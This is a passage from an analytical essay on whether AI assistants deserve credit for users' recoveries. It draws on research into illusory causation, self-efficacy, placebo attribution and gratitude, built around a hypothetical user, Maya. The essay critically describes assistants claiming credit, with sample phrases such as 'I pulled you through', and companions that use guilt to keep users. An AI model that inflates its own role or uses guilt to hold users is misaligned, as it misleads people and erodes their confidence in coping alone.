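Users can fill some gaps in the record. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT's memory can draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail as well as on chats, so an employer's emails might show how Maya got her interview. Phone calls and runs would still be missing. Users can also read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, so Maya could add that her sister phoned every week. But she would first have to notice the omission, which is harder than spotting a mistake. According to the same page, the summary doesn't include everything ChatGPT remembers, and the sources displayed under a response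 may not show every factor behind it.

Participants in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who built their own supportive chatbots, wanted to look back over past conversations and see how they had affected their well-being. One asked for a chart of how their mood changed after the chats. Another suggested linking the AI to a mood diary, with excerpts from conversations beside each day's entry. A chart like this for Maya would show her mood rising alongside sixty chats and no phone calls. Even if every point on it were correct, it would suggest that the chats were responsible for her recovery.

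People sometimes give a fuller account to a chatbot that has less information about them. *Remini* (2025) describes a chatbot that guides people who are close to each other through their shared memories. Participants saw it as an outsider with no knowledge of their past, so they felt they had to give more background than they normally would. One said that in ordinary conversation they talked about events but not much about how they had felt. The study wasn't about credit, and its participants had a loved one in the conversation with them, so they couldn't easily leave that person out. Still, the finding suggests a drawback of long-term memory in an assistant. If Maya assumes that the assistant already has her whole story, she has less reason to mention the people she hasn't told it about.

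### Annual recaps

The annual recap uses this one-sided record on a large scale. According to OpenAI's FAQ, *Your Year with ChatGPT* is available only to users who have turned on saved memories and chat history and have chatted more than a minimum amount. It leaves out temporary chats. The chat record is the right source for a look back at how someone used ChatGPT.

The official recap seems to have mostly described how people used ChatGPT. India Weekly lists light-hearted awards, an AI-generated picture of the user's interests, and "archetypes" such as the Navigator, a label for people who like to experiment with ChatGPT and compare it with its rivals. OpenAI put 22.9% of users in that group. The label doesn't explain why a user's year went well. None of these published descriptions mentions ChatGPT taking credit.

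Recaps that users request for themselves are riskier. Business Today's *ChatGPT Wrapped 2026*, published on 4 December, offers readers a prompt that asks for a recap of "the whole year including everything". It says the result can cover personal milestones and suggests asking for sections on relationships or personal achievements. The user is now asking how their life went rather than how they used ChatGPT, but the recap still draws mainly on their chats. Business Today warns that the recap is not a full record of what the user discussed. Even a full record would cover only what Maya brought to the chat, so a section on her relationships in 2026 could describe the assistant at length and omit the person who phoned every week.

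## Why users believe that the assistant made the difference

Maya can notice that a recap leaves out her sister, because she remembers the calls, but she can't observe how the spring would have gone without the assistant. Researchers address this problem by comparing groups with and without an assistant. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), for example, describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app with an AI coach called Sunnie. The trial tested whether the app raised students' wellbeing, protected them against a decline, or did both.

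Flourish gives its users an AI-generated weekly report on their mood, but no comparison group. They can't tell whether an improvement would have happened anyway, or whether the app prevented a decline when their mood stayed flat. Users can therefore give an assistant too little credit or too much, but too much is more likely because low periods usually ease on their own.

### Low periods that end anyway

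Suppose Maya's mood is usually about 6 out of 10 but sometimes drops to 2. She is most likely to try something new when it is at 2, and over the next week it will probably rise, whatever she tries. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, because the measurement after an extreme one tends to be closer to the average. A herbal tea, a new pillow and a chat with an assistant would all seem to work if she tried them on her worst nights.

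Professional services face the same difficulty. *Outcomes from a pilot psychological therapies service for UK military veterans* reports remission in 57% of those who completed treatment, but the service had no untreated group for comparison. Its authors acknowledge that very unwell patients may only have been able to improve. They could still compare their figure with published rates of recovery without treatment, which were well below 57%. Maya has only one recovery, so she has no rate to compare.

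Those published rates are substantial. *Estimating remission from untreated major depression* (2013) used 19 studies to estimate that, without treatment, 23% of adults in primary care would recover within three months, 32% within six and 53% within a year. *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety not receiving treatment* found a similar one-year rate, 54%, for young people with symptoms of depression or anxiety. *Statistical Issues in TBI Clinical Studies* cites an estimate by Posternak and colleagues that untreated depression lasts a median of at least about 23 weeks. Counting from early January, that would take Maya to the middle of June.

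A newer estimate is lower. Mekonen, Ford and colleagues (2022), in *What is the short-term remission rate for people with untreated depression?*, pooled 16 trials and found that 12.5% of people on waiting lists recovered within 12 weeks. They conclude that quick recovery without treatment is uncommon. The estimates probably differ partly because the studies included different groups of people, since the 2013 analysis also found lower remission among people on waiting lists than in primary care. The 2013 paper warns that its samples may have contained too many mild and moderate cases, so its figures may not apply to severe depression.

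Even so, many people would get better while using an assistant that did nothing for them. If a million adults like those in the 2013 estimate started using one, about 320,000 would recover within six months. All of them could truthfully say that they were depressed when they started using it and are now well.

People described as "untreated" may still have had help. In *Two in one*, a trial of an online programme for chronic pain and depressive symptoms, the waiting-list group also improved notably. The researchers suggest natural fluctuation and regression to the mean as possible reasons, but also that people may have looked for other help while they waited. Published rates of natural recovery probably include many people who had informal help, such as a weekly phone call from a sister.

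### Sixty good days out of a hundred

Psychologists who study how people judge causes often use a measure called ΔP, or "delta P". For an assistant, it is the chance of feeling better on days with the assistant minus the chance of feeling better on days without it:

ΔP = P(better | used) − P(better | not used)

Suppose that Sam, who uses an assistant more often than Maya does, keeps a diary for 100 days:

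| | Felt better | Did not feel better | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Did not use it | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Sam felt better on 60 of the 80 days with the assistant and on 15 of the 20 days without it, which is 75% in both cases. ΔP is therefore 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, and the diary gives him no reason to think that the assistant helped. Without the diary, he would have 60 memories of chatting and then feeling better. The 15 good days without a chat matter just as much to the calculation, but they are fewer and include no chat to remember.

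The assistant may have helped even if ΔP is zero. The comparison is fair only if the two kinds of day were otherwise alike. If Sam mostly opened the assistant on bad days, when he would normally have only a 50% chance of feeling better, 75% would be an improvement. The measure also covers only same-day effects, so it would miss a CV edit in March that led to a job in June.

People are bad at this kind of comparison, even with the numbers in front of them. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) review two decades of their own experiments on this mistake in *Illusions of causality*. In a typical one, participants see the records of 40 or 50 fictitious patients, one at a time, showing whether each patient took a drug and whether they recovered. The experimenters make recovery equally common with and without the drug, then ask how well the drug works. Participants often answer that it works to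 some degree. This illusion is strongest when most patients take the drug and most recover, because the two then coincide most often. In one experiment the researchers set each rate at either 80% or 20%, and people were misled most when both were 80%, which is close to Sam's figures of 80% and 75%.

Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025) used the same recovery rate as Sam's diary in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients to treated and non-treated conditions*. Across two experiments, 520 people each saw 48 patients with headaches, half of whom took a drug. Eighteen of the 24 patients recovered in each half. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average effectiveness rating was between 48 and 55, depending on the group of participants, although the correct answer was 0. Telling people that a coin toss had decided who got the drug, and even explaining why that matters,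 made no difference. Nearly nine in ten participants accepted that the untreated patients had got better by themselves, but most of them still gave the drug some or all of the credit when treated patients recovered.

The rating scale accounts for some of this effect. If a drug does nothing and zero is the lowest possible answer, every error makes the drug look better. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, asked 119 people whether a light on a machine caused electric shocks. Shocks came 75% of the time, whether the light was on or off. The average rating was 57 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 39 on a scale that also let people answer that the light prevented shocks, so the illusion was smaller but still clearly present.

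Ng and colleagues also asked participants how often shocks came with the light on and with it off. Their guess for the light being on, 72%, was nearly right, but their guess for it being off, 45%, was too low. If Sam made the same error, he would remember about 9 good days without the assistant instead of 15, and would conclude that it was helping. A diary could correct his memory, but he might still believe that the assistant helped. In a second experiment, where shocks came half the time, participants learned both rates accurately and still tended to see a causal link.

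### Why constant use makes it worse

These experiments used drugs and lights, not AI assistants, but an assistant fits the conditions for the illusion unusually well. Users can turn to it often, because it is always available and another message usually costs nothing extra. The good outcome is also frequent, because mood often improves by itself.

In another experiment that Matute and colleagues describe, participants decided which patients would get a useless drug. When the drug had no side effects, they gave it more often and believed more strongly that it worked. The researchers describe a vicious circle, in which people use a remedy more because it seems to work, and it seems to work better because they use it more. An assistant has no side effect as obvious as nausea that would make someone skip a day. If Sam used it on all 100 days, there would be no days without it to compare, so nobody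 could calculate ΔP.

Research on assistants themselves gives some support to the idea that repeated use matters. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the model seemed to them depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. That doesn't show that anyone was mistaken, since people may come to find a tool useful because it is. The study was also much shorter than Maya's half a year.

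A specific rival explanation does weaken the illusion. Barreiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people offered less money for a multivitamin after learning that modern diets already contain enough vitamins. In their own experiments, general instruction about random assignment had no such effect. When an assistant tells Maya's story without mentioning her sister or her running, it leaves out the explanations most likely to make her doubt its claim.

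### The same improvement, credited differently

A trial of placebo pills shows how much the credit can depend on what people believe they are taking. The participants all had irritable bowel syndrome, whose symptoms come and go. One group knew that their pills were placebos (called open-label). Others took part in a double-blind comparison, in which neither they nor the experimenters knew whether their pills contained placebo or peppermint oil. After six weeks, the open-label and double-blind placebo groups had improved by similar amounts.

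*Patients' experiences treated with open-label placebo versus double-blind placebo* (Haas, Ongaro and colleagues, 2022) analysed interviews with 25 of the participants. All 11 double-blind participants who felt better credited the pills; 7 were certain and 4 thought it probable. Of the 9 open-label participants who felt better, 4 credited the pills and 5 gave other reasons. One thought that coming in and meeting the doctors had helped. Another doubted that the placebo effect would work on them, although their symptom scores had improved dramatically.

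The numbers are very small, and the researchers sorted loose interview answers into categories themselves. The double-blind interviews also included people who had taken real peppermint oil, though the oil did no better than placebo in the trial. With those limits, the result suggests that people readily credit a treatment when they think it may contain something that works, and look for other explanations when they know it doesn't. Double-blind participants who felt better concluded from this that they must have had the peppermint.

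Maya is more like the double-blind participants. She knows that the assistant gives real advice, so when she feels better, the advice is an obvious explanation. When the assistant says something like "that was the turning point", it tells her which part of the advice worked. The comparison is limited because the assistant's advice may well have helped her more than a placebo would.

People's expectations of AI can also persist after a task that involved no AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people word puzzles and told some of them that an AI was adapting the task to help them. There was no AI, and the puzzles were equally hard for everyone. People who believed they had help expected to do better, and still did after finishing the puzzles. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will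 do* (2023), people performed better and responded faster with a sham AI even when the researchers told them to expect poor results from it. Belief in an assistant may therefore help a user. In that case the assistant's presence did contribute something, but it would still be wrong to credit its advice.

### When people keep the credit

People also have a strong tendency to credit themselves instead. Students, for example, tend to credit themselves for good results and blame luck for bad ones, which psychologists call self-serving bias. Maya may likewise credit herself for her new job.

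Recent work on responsibility suggests another reason why people might keep the credit. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a bank's lending team that had made a mistake, ranging from a filing error to discrimination against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants put more responsibility on the human when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, by between 7 and 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human on the team, although self-serving bias would lead them to blame the AI.

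The researchers think people hold the human responsible for what the pair produces because they see an AI as less autonomous, or less free to choose what it does. All four studies dealt with mistakes in imaginary workplaces, so applying this explanation to successes is a guess. If people do reason about successes in the same way, they would give the human most of the credit too, and self-serving bias would strengthen that tendency instead of opposing it. The explanation would also apply less to a companion chatbot that talks as if it had wishes and plans of its own, because users may see it as more autonomous.

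When users can see their own work, self-serving bias probably leads them to credit themselves more than the assistant. Maya wrote the applications and sat through the interview, and she knows how much effort both took. She may be unsure which sentences in her CV were hers, since people misjudge who did what in shared work, but she is unlikely to believe that the assistant got the job for her.

The illusion of causality seems more likely to prevail when she explains her mood, because no single effort of hers stands out and there was nearly always a recent chat to credit. The illusion doesn't depend on pride, either. In experiments that Matute and colleagues describe, people who only watched someone else give out a useless drug came to believe in it about as strongly as those who gave it out themselves.

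The outcome is harder to predict for someone who is still depressed. Depressed people tend to be less prone to the illusion in these experiments. Some psychologists think this is because they lack the usual self-serving biases, in which case they might also be slower to credit themselves. Matute and colleagues suggest it is at least partly because depressed people act less often and so see fewer coincidences. That protection might not extend to using an assistant, because sending a message takes so little effort that someone can do it every day from bed.

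The two tendencies don't always conflict, because asking for help is also something the user did. If the assistant told Maya "I pulled you through", she might reject it as an insult to her efforts. She could more easily accept "You were brave enough to reach out, and our talks turned things around", which praises her and still gives the assistant credit for the recovery.

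## What crediting a helper does to confidence in coping alone

If Maya accepts that the assistant turned things around, the belief may do her no harm while she is well, but it could leave her feeling less able to get through the next setback by herself. The psychologist Albert Bandura gave the standard account of how this could happen, and a small experiment with a fake herbal pill later tested part of it. There appears to be no similar experiment with an AI assistant.

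### How success builds confidence

Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, distinguishes the belief that an action will bring a result from the belief that one can carry out the action. Maya may be sure that people who keep applying eventually find work, and still doubt that she could keep applying. Self-efficacy is the second belief. In Bandura's theory, it influences whether people try to cope at all, how hard they try, and how long they keep going when things go badly. People who lack the skill for a task will still not succeed through confidence alone.

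People judge their own abilities from four kinds of evidence: what they have managed before, what they see others manage, what others tell them, and how their bodies feel. Past performance is especially persuasive. Encouragement is weaker because it isn't based on their own experience, and a few failures can quickly undo its effect.

But people have to interpret their successes. Bandura argues that a success raises self-efficacy more when people credit it to skill than to luck or special outside help, and that the more help they had, the more likely they are to credit the help. Maya's recovery could therefore be the best evidence she has that she can cope, or hardly any evidence, depending on what she thinks caused it. An easy success also suggests more ability than the same success after a long struggle, so telling Maya that she fought heroically may not be the best way to build her confidence.

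People with low self-efficacy then return to the helper. Bandura (1982), in *Self efficacy mechanism in human agency*, describes "proxy control", in which people look for security through someone with more power or skill instead of acting for themselves. He cites experiments in which people who believed they were good at coping dealt with a threat themselves, while people who believed they were less skilled readily handed control to someone else, which spared them effort and stress. Bandura expects such dependence to reinforce itself, because people who hand over control also lose the chance to build the skills they think they lack. If Maya opens the assistant at the first sign of trouble, she will seldom find out whether she could have managed alone.

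Help is not harmful in itself, and Bandura rejects the idea that people must struggle unaided to believe in themselves. The phobia treatment he favours begins with a great deal of help, and the therapist may even face the feared situation alongside the client. The therapist then withdraws the help and the client practises alone in varied settings, which removes most remaining doubt about who is doing the coping. Maya has already had some of this practice, because she did her interview alone.

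### A pill that got the credit

In *The Effect of Attributional Processes Concerning Medication Taking on Return of Fear* (2008), Powers, Smits and colleagues changed what people believed about their recovery after it had happened. They recruited 95 people with a marked fear of enclosed spaces. Most were students, and 12 were patients who had refused an MRI scan because of the fear. In the main test, each person lay for up to two minutes in a black wooden box about the size of a coffin, with the door closed but unlocked. They then rated their peak fear from 0 to 100.

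The treatment was exposure, which means facing the feared thing until the fear subsides. People spent six periods of up to five minutes in an identical box. Beforehand, 55 of them swallowed a capsule of vitamin C, which the researchers presented as "Adomoxin", a herbal supplement they were testing for its effects on memory. Another 15 had the exposure without a capsule, 15 had a sham treatment with pulsing lights and sounds, and 10 waited without treatment.

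Exposure reduced fear, and the pill made no detectable difference. After measuring this improvement, the researchers showed the 55 pill-takers a video with one of three randomly assigned explanations of what they had swallowed. Some were told that Adomoxin was a sedative that had made the exposure easier, others that it was a stimulant that had made it harder, and the rest that the capsule was a placebo that had done nothing. Those in the sedative group were told that their fear in the box had probably been "much lower than it would have been without the medication". An AI assistant makes the same kind of counterfactual claim when it tells a user "without our talks you'd still be stuck".

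Everyone came back a week later for another test, and the pill-takers knew that they would get no pill this time.

| Explanation of the pill | People | Peak fear before treatment | After treatment | One week later | Fear returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It calmed you | 17 | 66 | 20 | 50 | 39% |
| It stimulated you | 20 | 65 | 20 | 16 | 0% |
| It did nothing | 18 | 65 | 24 | 16 | 0% |
| No pill taken | 15 | 70 | 19 | 15 | 0% |

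The last column shows the percentage of people whose fear rose by more than measurement error could easily explain. In a group of 17, 39% means six or seven people. Fear scores in that group varied widely at the follow-up, so the average of 50 includes both people who were badly frightened again and others who had kept most of their improvement. As a group, they no longer did better than people who had received the sham treatment or no treatment.

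The three pill groups had the same treatment and had improved equally before they saw the video. The researchers changed only the explanation for a recovery that had already happened. At the follow-up, people who thought they had taken a sedative rated their overall improvement about as highly as people who thought they had taken a placebo, but they gave the pill more of the credit. An assistant that tells Maya in June why she has recovered since January would similarly be explaining a recovery after it happened.

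Confidence seems to explain much of the effect. Before getting into the box, people rated how confident they were that they could cope, for example by staying in control of their actions. These ratings fell in the sedative group, and the fall statistically accounted for the return of fear. Powers's dissertation on the same experiment, *Attribunal processes concerning medication taking and their subsequent effects on fear reduction*, reports that people's belief in the pill's helpfulness accounted for most of the effect. The two results fit together if crediting the pill lowered confidence and low confidence brought back the fear. But the researchers randomised the explanation, not people's confidence. Someone who already felt dread outside the box might report low confidence and then high fear without the low confidence causing the fear.

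The stimulant explanation was meant to make people more confident by leading them to believe that they had succeeded in spite of the pill. They did rate the pill as a hindrance, but they did no better than the placebo group. The experiment therefore doesn't support exaggerating Maya's part in her recovery, though it had little chance of detecting a benefit because nobody's fear returned in either group.

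### Earlier experiments and attempts to repeat them

The psychologists Gerald Davison and Stuart Valins had tested the idea almost 40 years earlier, in 1969. They gave people electric shocks, then a pill, then more shocks. They had secretly halved the strength of the second set, so the participants seemed to have become tougher. Half of them then learned that the pill was a placebo. In a final test, these people tolerated more shock than those who still believed that a drug had helped them. The claustrophobia experiment went further, because its participants had actually become less afraid before anyone told them why.

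Other attempts to change behaviour through false explanations have mostly had little success. Bandura's 1977 review describes studies in which researchers misled people with phobias into believing that their bodies stayed calm near the thing they feared. The better-designed studies found little or no effect. Persuading people that their agitation came from a harmless source did not significantly reduce chronic anxiety, and researchers failed to reproduce some of the benefits reported for other problems.

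These studies suggest that explanations are a poor way to create confidence from nothing. They are not failed replications of the pill experiment, which came three decades later and weakened an improvement people had already made. Taking confidence away may be easier, particularly a week after a single half-hour of treatment, when people have had little chance to test themselves. Powers and colleagues called for a larger trial with more severely affected patients, but a direct replication is hard to find.

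### Patients who credited their tablets

The best evidence from patients concerns panic disorder, in which people have repeated attacks of intense fear. In *Alprazolam and exposure for panic disorder with agoraphobia*, Basoglu, Marks and colleagues (1994) studied patients who had taken either the tranquilliser alprazolam or a placebo for eight weeks, along with exposure or relaxation. The 40 patients who had improved a lot by the end of treatment rated how far their gains came from the tablets or from their own efforts. They then came off the tablets over eight weeks, and the researchers followed them until week 43. Patients who had credited the tablets and felt less confident of coping without them had worse withdrawal symptoms and lost more of their gains.

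The link appeared even among patients on placebo, who had no drug to withdraw from, so their relapses can't have been a purely chemical effect. Withdrawal could still explain some of the link, which was stronger among patients on alprazolam.

Biondi and Picardi found a starker pattern in a small 2003 report on panic disorder. According to Powers and colleagues' summary, 60% of the patients who credited their medication relapsed after combined treatment, while none of those who credited themselves did.

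Both findings are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. A patient who still feels shaky in week 8 may credit the tablets because she senses that she can't manage without them. Her attribution would then predict relapse without causing it. Basoglu and colleagues could rule out some explanations of this kind. Patients who were older, had been more ill at the start or had expected more from the drug were more likely to credit it, but none of these factors independently predicted relapse. It is harder to rule out the effect of a patient's private sense of being unwell.

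The pill experiment avoids that objection because chance decided who would credit the pill. The panic study avoids some objections to the experiment because its participants were patients with a serious disorder and the researchers followed them for months. Together, the studies make it likely that crediting a pill can undermine a recovery, at least from an anxiety disorder.

Crediting a treatment isn't always a bad sign, though. *Proximal and Long-Term Participants’ Perspectives on Approach Bias Modification for Smoking Cessation* (2026) reports interviews with people who had done computer-based training to help them stop smoking. Four years later, about half named the training or the study as the main reason they had stopped, and the others named their health or family. The researchers think crediting the training helps people keep their gains, and suggest encouraging it. They group the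 training with internal causes, perhaps because people can keep what they learn from it, whereas a tablet stops working once people stop taking it. If Maya learned from the assistant's edits how to write her next CV, she could credit the assistant as a teacher and still feel more capable. That would be harder if she believed the assistant had simply done the work for her.

### Who acts in the story of a recovery

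Former therapy clients who are doing well tend to describe their recovery as their own victory over a particular problem, while some thoughtful but less happy clients focus on the therapist and the relationship. They all gave these accounts after therapy ended, so being well may have led people to remember themselves as more active than they were.

*Living into the story* (2012) provides better evidence on the order of events. Before starting therapy and after every session, 47 adults wrote about themselves and completed a measure of mental health. Researchers coded almost 600 of these narratives for agency and coherence. Agency increased over the course of therapy, but coherence did not. The increases in agency came before the associated improvements in mental health, whatever the person's personality or background.

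The stories became more confident before people improved, which suggests that people weren't simply telling more confident stories because they felt better. This order doesn't prove that the stories caused the improvement, since therapy might have changed something else that showed up in people's writing before it showed up in their symptoms. Describing yourself as in charge is also different from taking all the credit. Maya could write that she had taken charge of her life again and, in the next line, that the assistant had shown her how. The findings are a reason to be wary of accounts in which the assistant does everything and Maya is only rescued.

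People don't necessarily give a helper most of the credit when they explain their recovery without prompting. In *Therapy Processes Associated With Sudden Gains in Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, Lemmens, DeRubeis and colleagues (2021) studied patients whose depression had lifted sharply between one session and the next. About 40% of depressed patients in therapy have a sudden gain like this. Raters watched recordings of the following session and noted how patients explained the change. Of the 12 patients who gave reasons, most pointed to things they had started doing or beliefs they had changed, and only two connected the gain with the previous session. If Maya's mood had lifted sharply in the middle of March, she might likewise have credited her running. An assistant that called its chat on 14 March the turning point would replace an explanation that gives her something to rely on next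 time.

### A helper that doesn't go away

A pill is a poor model for an assistant. The participants in the claustrophobia experiment knew almost nothing about Adomoxin except what the researchers told them, so they had little reason to doubt the video. Maya has half a year of memories, including mornings when she went running without speaking to anyone, so she may not believe an assistant that takes all the credit. An assistant, unlike a pill, can also teach people to write a CV and point out that they handled a difficult phone call well. Bandura thinks people try harder when they get both practical help and persuasion that they are capable than when they get the help alone.

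A chatbot might also discourage people in ways that a pill cannot. Bandura cites research by the psychologist Ellen Langer suggesting that the mere presence of a very confident person makes others worse at routine skills they already have. Those confident people were human, so we can only guess that a chatbot's fluent, assured replies have the same effect.

The biggest difference is that the pill-takers had to face the box again without their pill, so those who thought it had calmed them had lost what they believed they needed. If the researchers had given them another pill, the fear might never have returned. Maya's assistant will probably be there at her next setback, so her lower confidence might cause no visible relapse. Instead, she would get into the habit of asking for help earlier and more often, which she might see as good sense.

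Research on anxiety gives some reason to worry about an aid that remains in use. Anxious people often rely on what psychologists call safety behaviours, such as never going out without a friend or a bottle of tablets. Powers, Smits and Telch (2004) describe a study in which people with panic disorder improved more in a 20-minute exposure session if they dropped these behaviours than if they kept using them. In another, patients who had finished eight weeks of group therapy did better at follow-up if they then had help giving up their safety behaviours. Asking an assistant to check a spreadsheet would not be a safety behaviour, but chatting with it about a fear could become one if the user comes to feel unsafe without it.

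Confidence may also make an aid easier to give up. In *Self-efficacy enhancement can facilitate hypnotic tapering in patients with primary insomnia*, Yang, Tseng and colleagues tried to raise the self-efficacy of 24 long-term users of sleeping pills before reducing their dose, and concluded that this could make the reduction easier. A user who relies on an AI assistant might need similar help before using it less, though giving up a chatbot causes nothing like the sleepless nights that can follow a reduction in sleeping pills.

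Even an assistant that seems permanent can disappear. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users who believed the model had got them through a bad time had to do without it, much like the people returning to the box. They could still use other chatbots, but that would help only those who credited chatbots in general rather than GPT-4o.

The helper may, however, deserve the credit. If Maya really couldn't have written a decent CV alone, low confidence about the next one would be accurate, and false confidence might lose her an interview. In the pill experiment the explanation was false, because the pill people took before overcoming their fear was only a vitamin. An assistant that takes credit does the same kind of harm to the extent that it persuades users they can't do things they can.

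### Lost confidence among AI users

Many AI users describe losing confidence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 in the summer of 2025 about dependence on chatbots. A quarter (74) agreed that they were dependent. They typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but session length did not clearly differ between the two groups.

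One of the 74 wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot", although they knew that learning without one was possible. Another had begun to doubt their abilities ("maybe I don't actually have as many skills as I think I do") and to wonder whether using chatbots had given them a false sense of security. This second person was crediting past successes to the chatbot rather than to their own skill, and losing confidence, as Bandura's theory predicts. This could have happened without the chatbot claiming any credit, because the user could see how much of the work it had done.

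The questionnaire did not measure attribution, and it could not show whether dependence lowered confidence or people with low confidence became dependent. Dependence was also hard to measure, because even the 74 tended to disagree with statements on existing scales meant to detect it, such as that they could not bear losing access. Only five of them used chatbots for companionship, so their answers are more relevant to work and study than to recovery from a hard time. One did report having to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious.

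*From Reliance to Overreliance* is closer to Maya's situation because it examines conversations with AI companions. Some users repeatedly asked their companion to interpret their feelings or relationships. This deference appeared alongside signs of dependency in six cases and undermined confidence in two. These cases are too few to show whether the deference came first, and people who already doubt their own judgement have a reason to ask for someone else's.

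Experiments can show whether AI use comes before poorer performance alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 participants in all. In the second, people worked on 11 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Those who had used the AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others. They also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could have been due to chance. The first experiment found larger gaps in both solving and skipping, although its rules for excluding participants may have left more people who were weaker at maths in the AI group.

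Most people with access to the AI in the second experiment said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved fewer problems and skipped more than those who had asked for hints. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Bandura would expect people with low self-efficacy to give up sooner. But the experiments measured solving and skipping, not self-efficacy, and Liu and colleagues suggest more simply that people had got used to immediate answers. Those who asked for answers had also practised less. Getting used to immediate answers or practising less would lower persistence or performance even if people gave the AI no credit.

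*Authorship Drift* (2026) measured self-efficacy in people writing with a language model. Their confidence in their own writing fell during the session while their trust in the model rose. Those whose confidence declined had mostly asked the model to edit their text, while those who recovered it had more often asked for a review and done the rewriting themselves. The researchers suggest that instant revisions give writers less opportunity to develop their skills or to credit the result to their own effort. They also compared how much of the text participants had written with how much participants felt was their own. Perceived authorship is a form of attribution, but it concerns who wrote a text, which is narrower than who brought about a success.

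Using AI doesn't always lower confidence. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026) notes that programming students in one study gained self-efficacy from using ChatGPT, and that broader reviews in education find no overall effect on it, even where performance improves. These averages may hide opposite effects on people who use AI to learn and people who use it to avoid learning.

Two recent studies measure how people divide credit or responsibility between themselves and an AI. In their studies of the bank's mistake, Nyilasy and colleagues also asked participants whether working with the teammate made them question their abilities. Responsibility and self-doubt are nearly the right things to measure, but because the studies were about a mistake, there was no success to credit to anyone.

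The other, *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, by Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), concerns real collaboration. They traced who had shaped the goals of 638 pieces of work done with AI. The models did only 11% to 26% of this shaping overall, but considerably more of it for the small, concrete requirements. In a separate user study, seeing this kind of analysis shifted participants' views of the contributions by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. An explanation given afterwards can therefore change how much credit people give an AI, as the video did with the pill. A trial modelled on the pill experiment could test whether they then feel, and are, less able to do the work alone.

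## How gratitude for help can become loyalty to a product

Suppose Maya's confidence survives. She writes her own reports in the new job, and when she has a bad week she goes running and rings her sister. A colleague shows her another assistant that is just as good and costs half as much, but Maya doesn't want to switch. It would feel like dropping a friend who had stood by her. She copes well without the assistant, so she isn't dependent on it, but she is loyal to it. Someone else could be dependent without being loyal, if they turned to a chatbot twenty times a day but always used whichever was cheapest.

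Gratitude is a likely route to this kind of loyalty. Maya first has to believe that the assistant did something valuable for her. She also forms a view of why it helped. She may then feel grateful or indebted, or she may feel neither, as she would with a calculator. If she feels grateful, she may think better of the assistant and want to keep using it. By taking credit, the assistant could make its help look larger and more caring than it was.

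### Why thoughtful help creates a bond

Algoe, Haidt and Gable (2008), in *Beyond Reciprocity*, studied gratitude in three sororities at the University of Virginia, where each new member received presents and treats from an older member for four days and learned who she was only at the end. 78 new members filled in 496 short questionnaires, typically about half an hour after each treat. They were more grateful when they liked the gift and thought the giver had been thoughtful. Expensive gifts also brought more gratitude, apparently because they seemed more thoughtful. The researchers took thoughtfulness as a sign of responsiveness, the sense that someone understands, values and cares about you.

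New members who had felt more grateful that week rated the relationship more highly a month later. The association was large (d = 1.04, where 0.8 is conventionally large), but it is based on data from 39 women, and the more grateful women did not report spending more time with their older member. It is also a correlation, so the gratitude may only have been a sign that the two people suited each other.

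The new members began to feel close to their helpers before they knew who the helpers were. That makes it easier to imagine a user growing close to a helper she never meets, although these women knew that a real person had gone shopping for them.

In *Find, Remind, and Bind* (2012), Sara Algoe later developed these ideas into a theory that gratitude evolved to strengthen relationships with responsive partners. Gratitude helps people find such partners, reminds them of the ones they have, and binds them more closely to those partners. A recap of how the assistant stood by Maya in the spring could give her such a reminder.

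The theory also suggests how gratitude toward a chatbot might mislead people. Among people, someone who takes the trouble to understand you is probably a good person to have around when you next need help. A chatbot can easily produce understanding words for anyone, and its maker can change or withdraw it next month. Its warmth is therefore much weaker evidence of future support than a friend's, even if it feels similar.

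### Gratitude, debt and customers

Indebtedness is the uncomfortable feeling of having to repay someone. In 2006, Jo-Ann Tsang found that people's gratitude, but not their indebtedness, depended on why they thought someone had helped them. Chan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness*, repeated two of Tsang's studies with 759 American students. In one, the students recalled a real favour from someone who had either meant well or had a selfish motive. The motive accounted for about a third of the variation in gratitude and almost none of the variation in indebtedness. In the other, which used an invented favour, it accounted for 16% and 1%.

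The students also felt less grateful (r = −0.28) and slightly more indebted (r = 0.17) when they thought the helper expected something in return.

If this carries over to AI, Maya's gratitude will depend partly on whether she thinks the assistant cared. A user who thinks the product helps in return for a subscription fee would probably feel less grateful for the same CV edit. When the assistant says "I'm so glad I was there to get you through it", it claims credit for the result and also suggests a kind motive. A hint that Maya owes the assistant something might make her feel more indebted and less grateful. Companions that make users feel guilty about leaving may keep some of them through obligation, which would look the same as affection in the company's usage figures.

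The link from gratitude to repayment is less well established. Chan, Lim and colleagues note that a well-known experiment found grateful people more likely to return help, but that a later replication attempt found no such link for gratitude or indebtedness. *Gratitude Intervention Evokes Indebtedness* cites a study in which people used the two terms more or less interchangeably, so a user who writes "I owe you my life" may be feeling gratitude, indebtedness or both.

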